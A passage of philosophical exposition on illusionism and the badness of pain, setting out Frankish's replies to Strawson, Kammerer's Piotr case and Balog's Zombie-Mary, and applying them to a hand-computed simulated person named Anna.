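Strawson says that if Dennett is right, nobody has ever really suffered. If Dennett's view did imply this, a pain on paper couldn't matter, and neither could Anna's pain. Frankish replies that we can pick out pains by pointing to examples, such as the state he would be in if somebody punched him on the nose. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Illusionists likewise offer an account of what pain is, and that account would be false if there were no pains.

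François Kammerer, an illusionist himself, thinks this doesn't answer everything. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night and for one hour feels the worst pain imaginable. Piotr can't move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten the pain, which has no lasting effect on him. The hour seems terrible because of how it feels. Kammerer then imagines Zombie Piotr, who goes through the same physical and functional states without any phenomenal properties. If phenomenal properties make suffering bad, Kammerer argues, it would be an "amazing coincidence" if Zombie Piotr's nights were exactly as bad as Piotr's.

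Frankish says that when he imagines Piotr's pain, he recalls the worst pain he has ever had and adds the thought that it has a special subjective quality. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls had no such quality and was still terrible. When we imagine Zombie Piotr, we picture a few labels, such as "desire" and "judgment", and naturally find them less upsetting. But if we could imagine his whole state in detail, we would be imagining the same thing we remembered when we thought about Piotr.

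Frankish also considers removing Piotr's reactions to pain but keeping the feel. Piotr would be in agony, yet relaxed, able to think pleasant thoughts, free of any wish for relief, and unaware that he was in pain. Frankish can't imagine this, and doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feel. His view gets some support from the morphine patients who say that their pain is still intense but no longer bothers them. They still have the feel, if there is one, but much of the badness has gone.

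Balog thinks illusionism would destroy our moral concepts. Her example is Zombie-Mary, a brilliant scientist with no feelings. At the scene of a road accident, Zombie-Mary has no gut reaction, aversion or sadness, and Balog says Zombie-Mary can't understand why pain is bad. But Balog also describes her as a physical duplicate of someone with ordinary feelings, so she would turn pale, look away and be unable to stop thinking about the accident. The example is persuasive because we imagine a woman who stays calm, and an illusionist agrees that such a woman would lack something important.

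Frankish thinks pain is bad because it takes over our attention, disrupts our thoughts, makes us anxious and helpless, and creates an overwhelming desire for relief. He considers it bad in itself, not because of something else it leads to, and he sees no reason why a functional state can't be bad in that way. If a calculation by hand really had all these reactions, it would be as bad as Anna's burn, and nobody could excuse it by saying the feeling was only simulated.

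He denies that the illusion gives experience its value. Introspection lets people worry about a pain or find ways to bear it, but the pain would be bad even without introspection, as an injured dog's pain presumably is. A clerk therefore couldn't make Anna's program harmless by removing the part that monitors her reactions. This might spare her some worry about her hand, but the pain would remain.

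Frankish also thinks consciousness comes in many forms and degrees, with no sharp line between creatures that have it and creatures that don't. He suggests mapping creatures by how they respond to various stimuli, and asking how we should care about each one instead of whether we should. On such a map, the toy machine would be at or below the bottom, and programs of increasing complexity would fill the gap between it and Anna.

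He expects this to turn questions about other minds into scientific questions, because there are no hidden feels to guess at. This helps with animals, which clearly do react. The clerk's desk is even easier to inspect, since anyone could read every entry. But someone who had read them all could still wonder whether they were reactions or only descriptions of reactions, and denying that phenomenal properties exist doesn't answer that.
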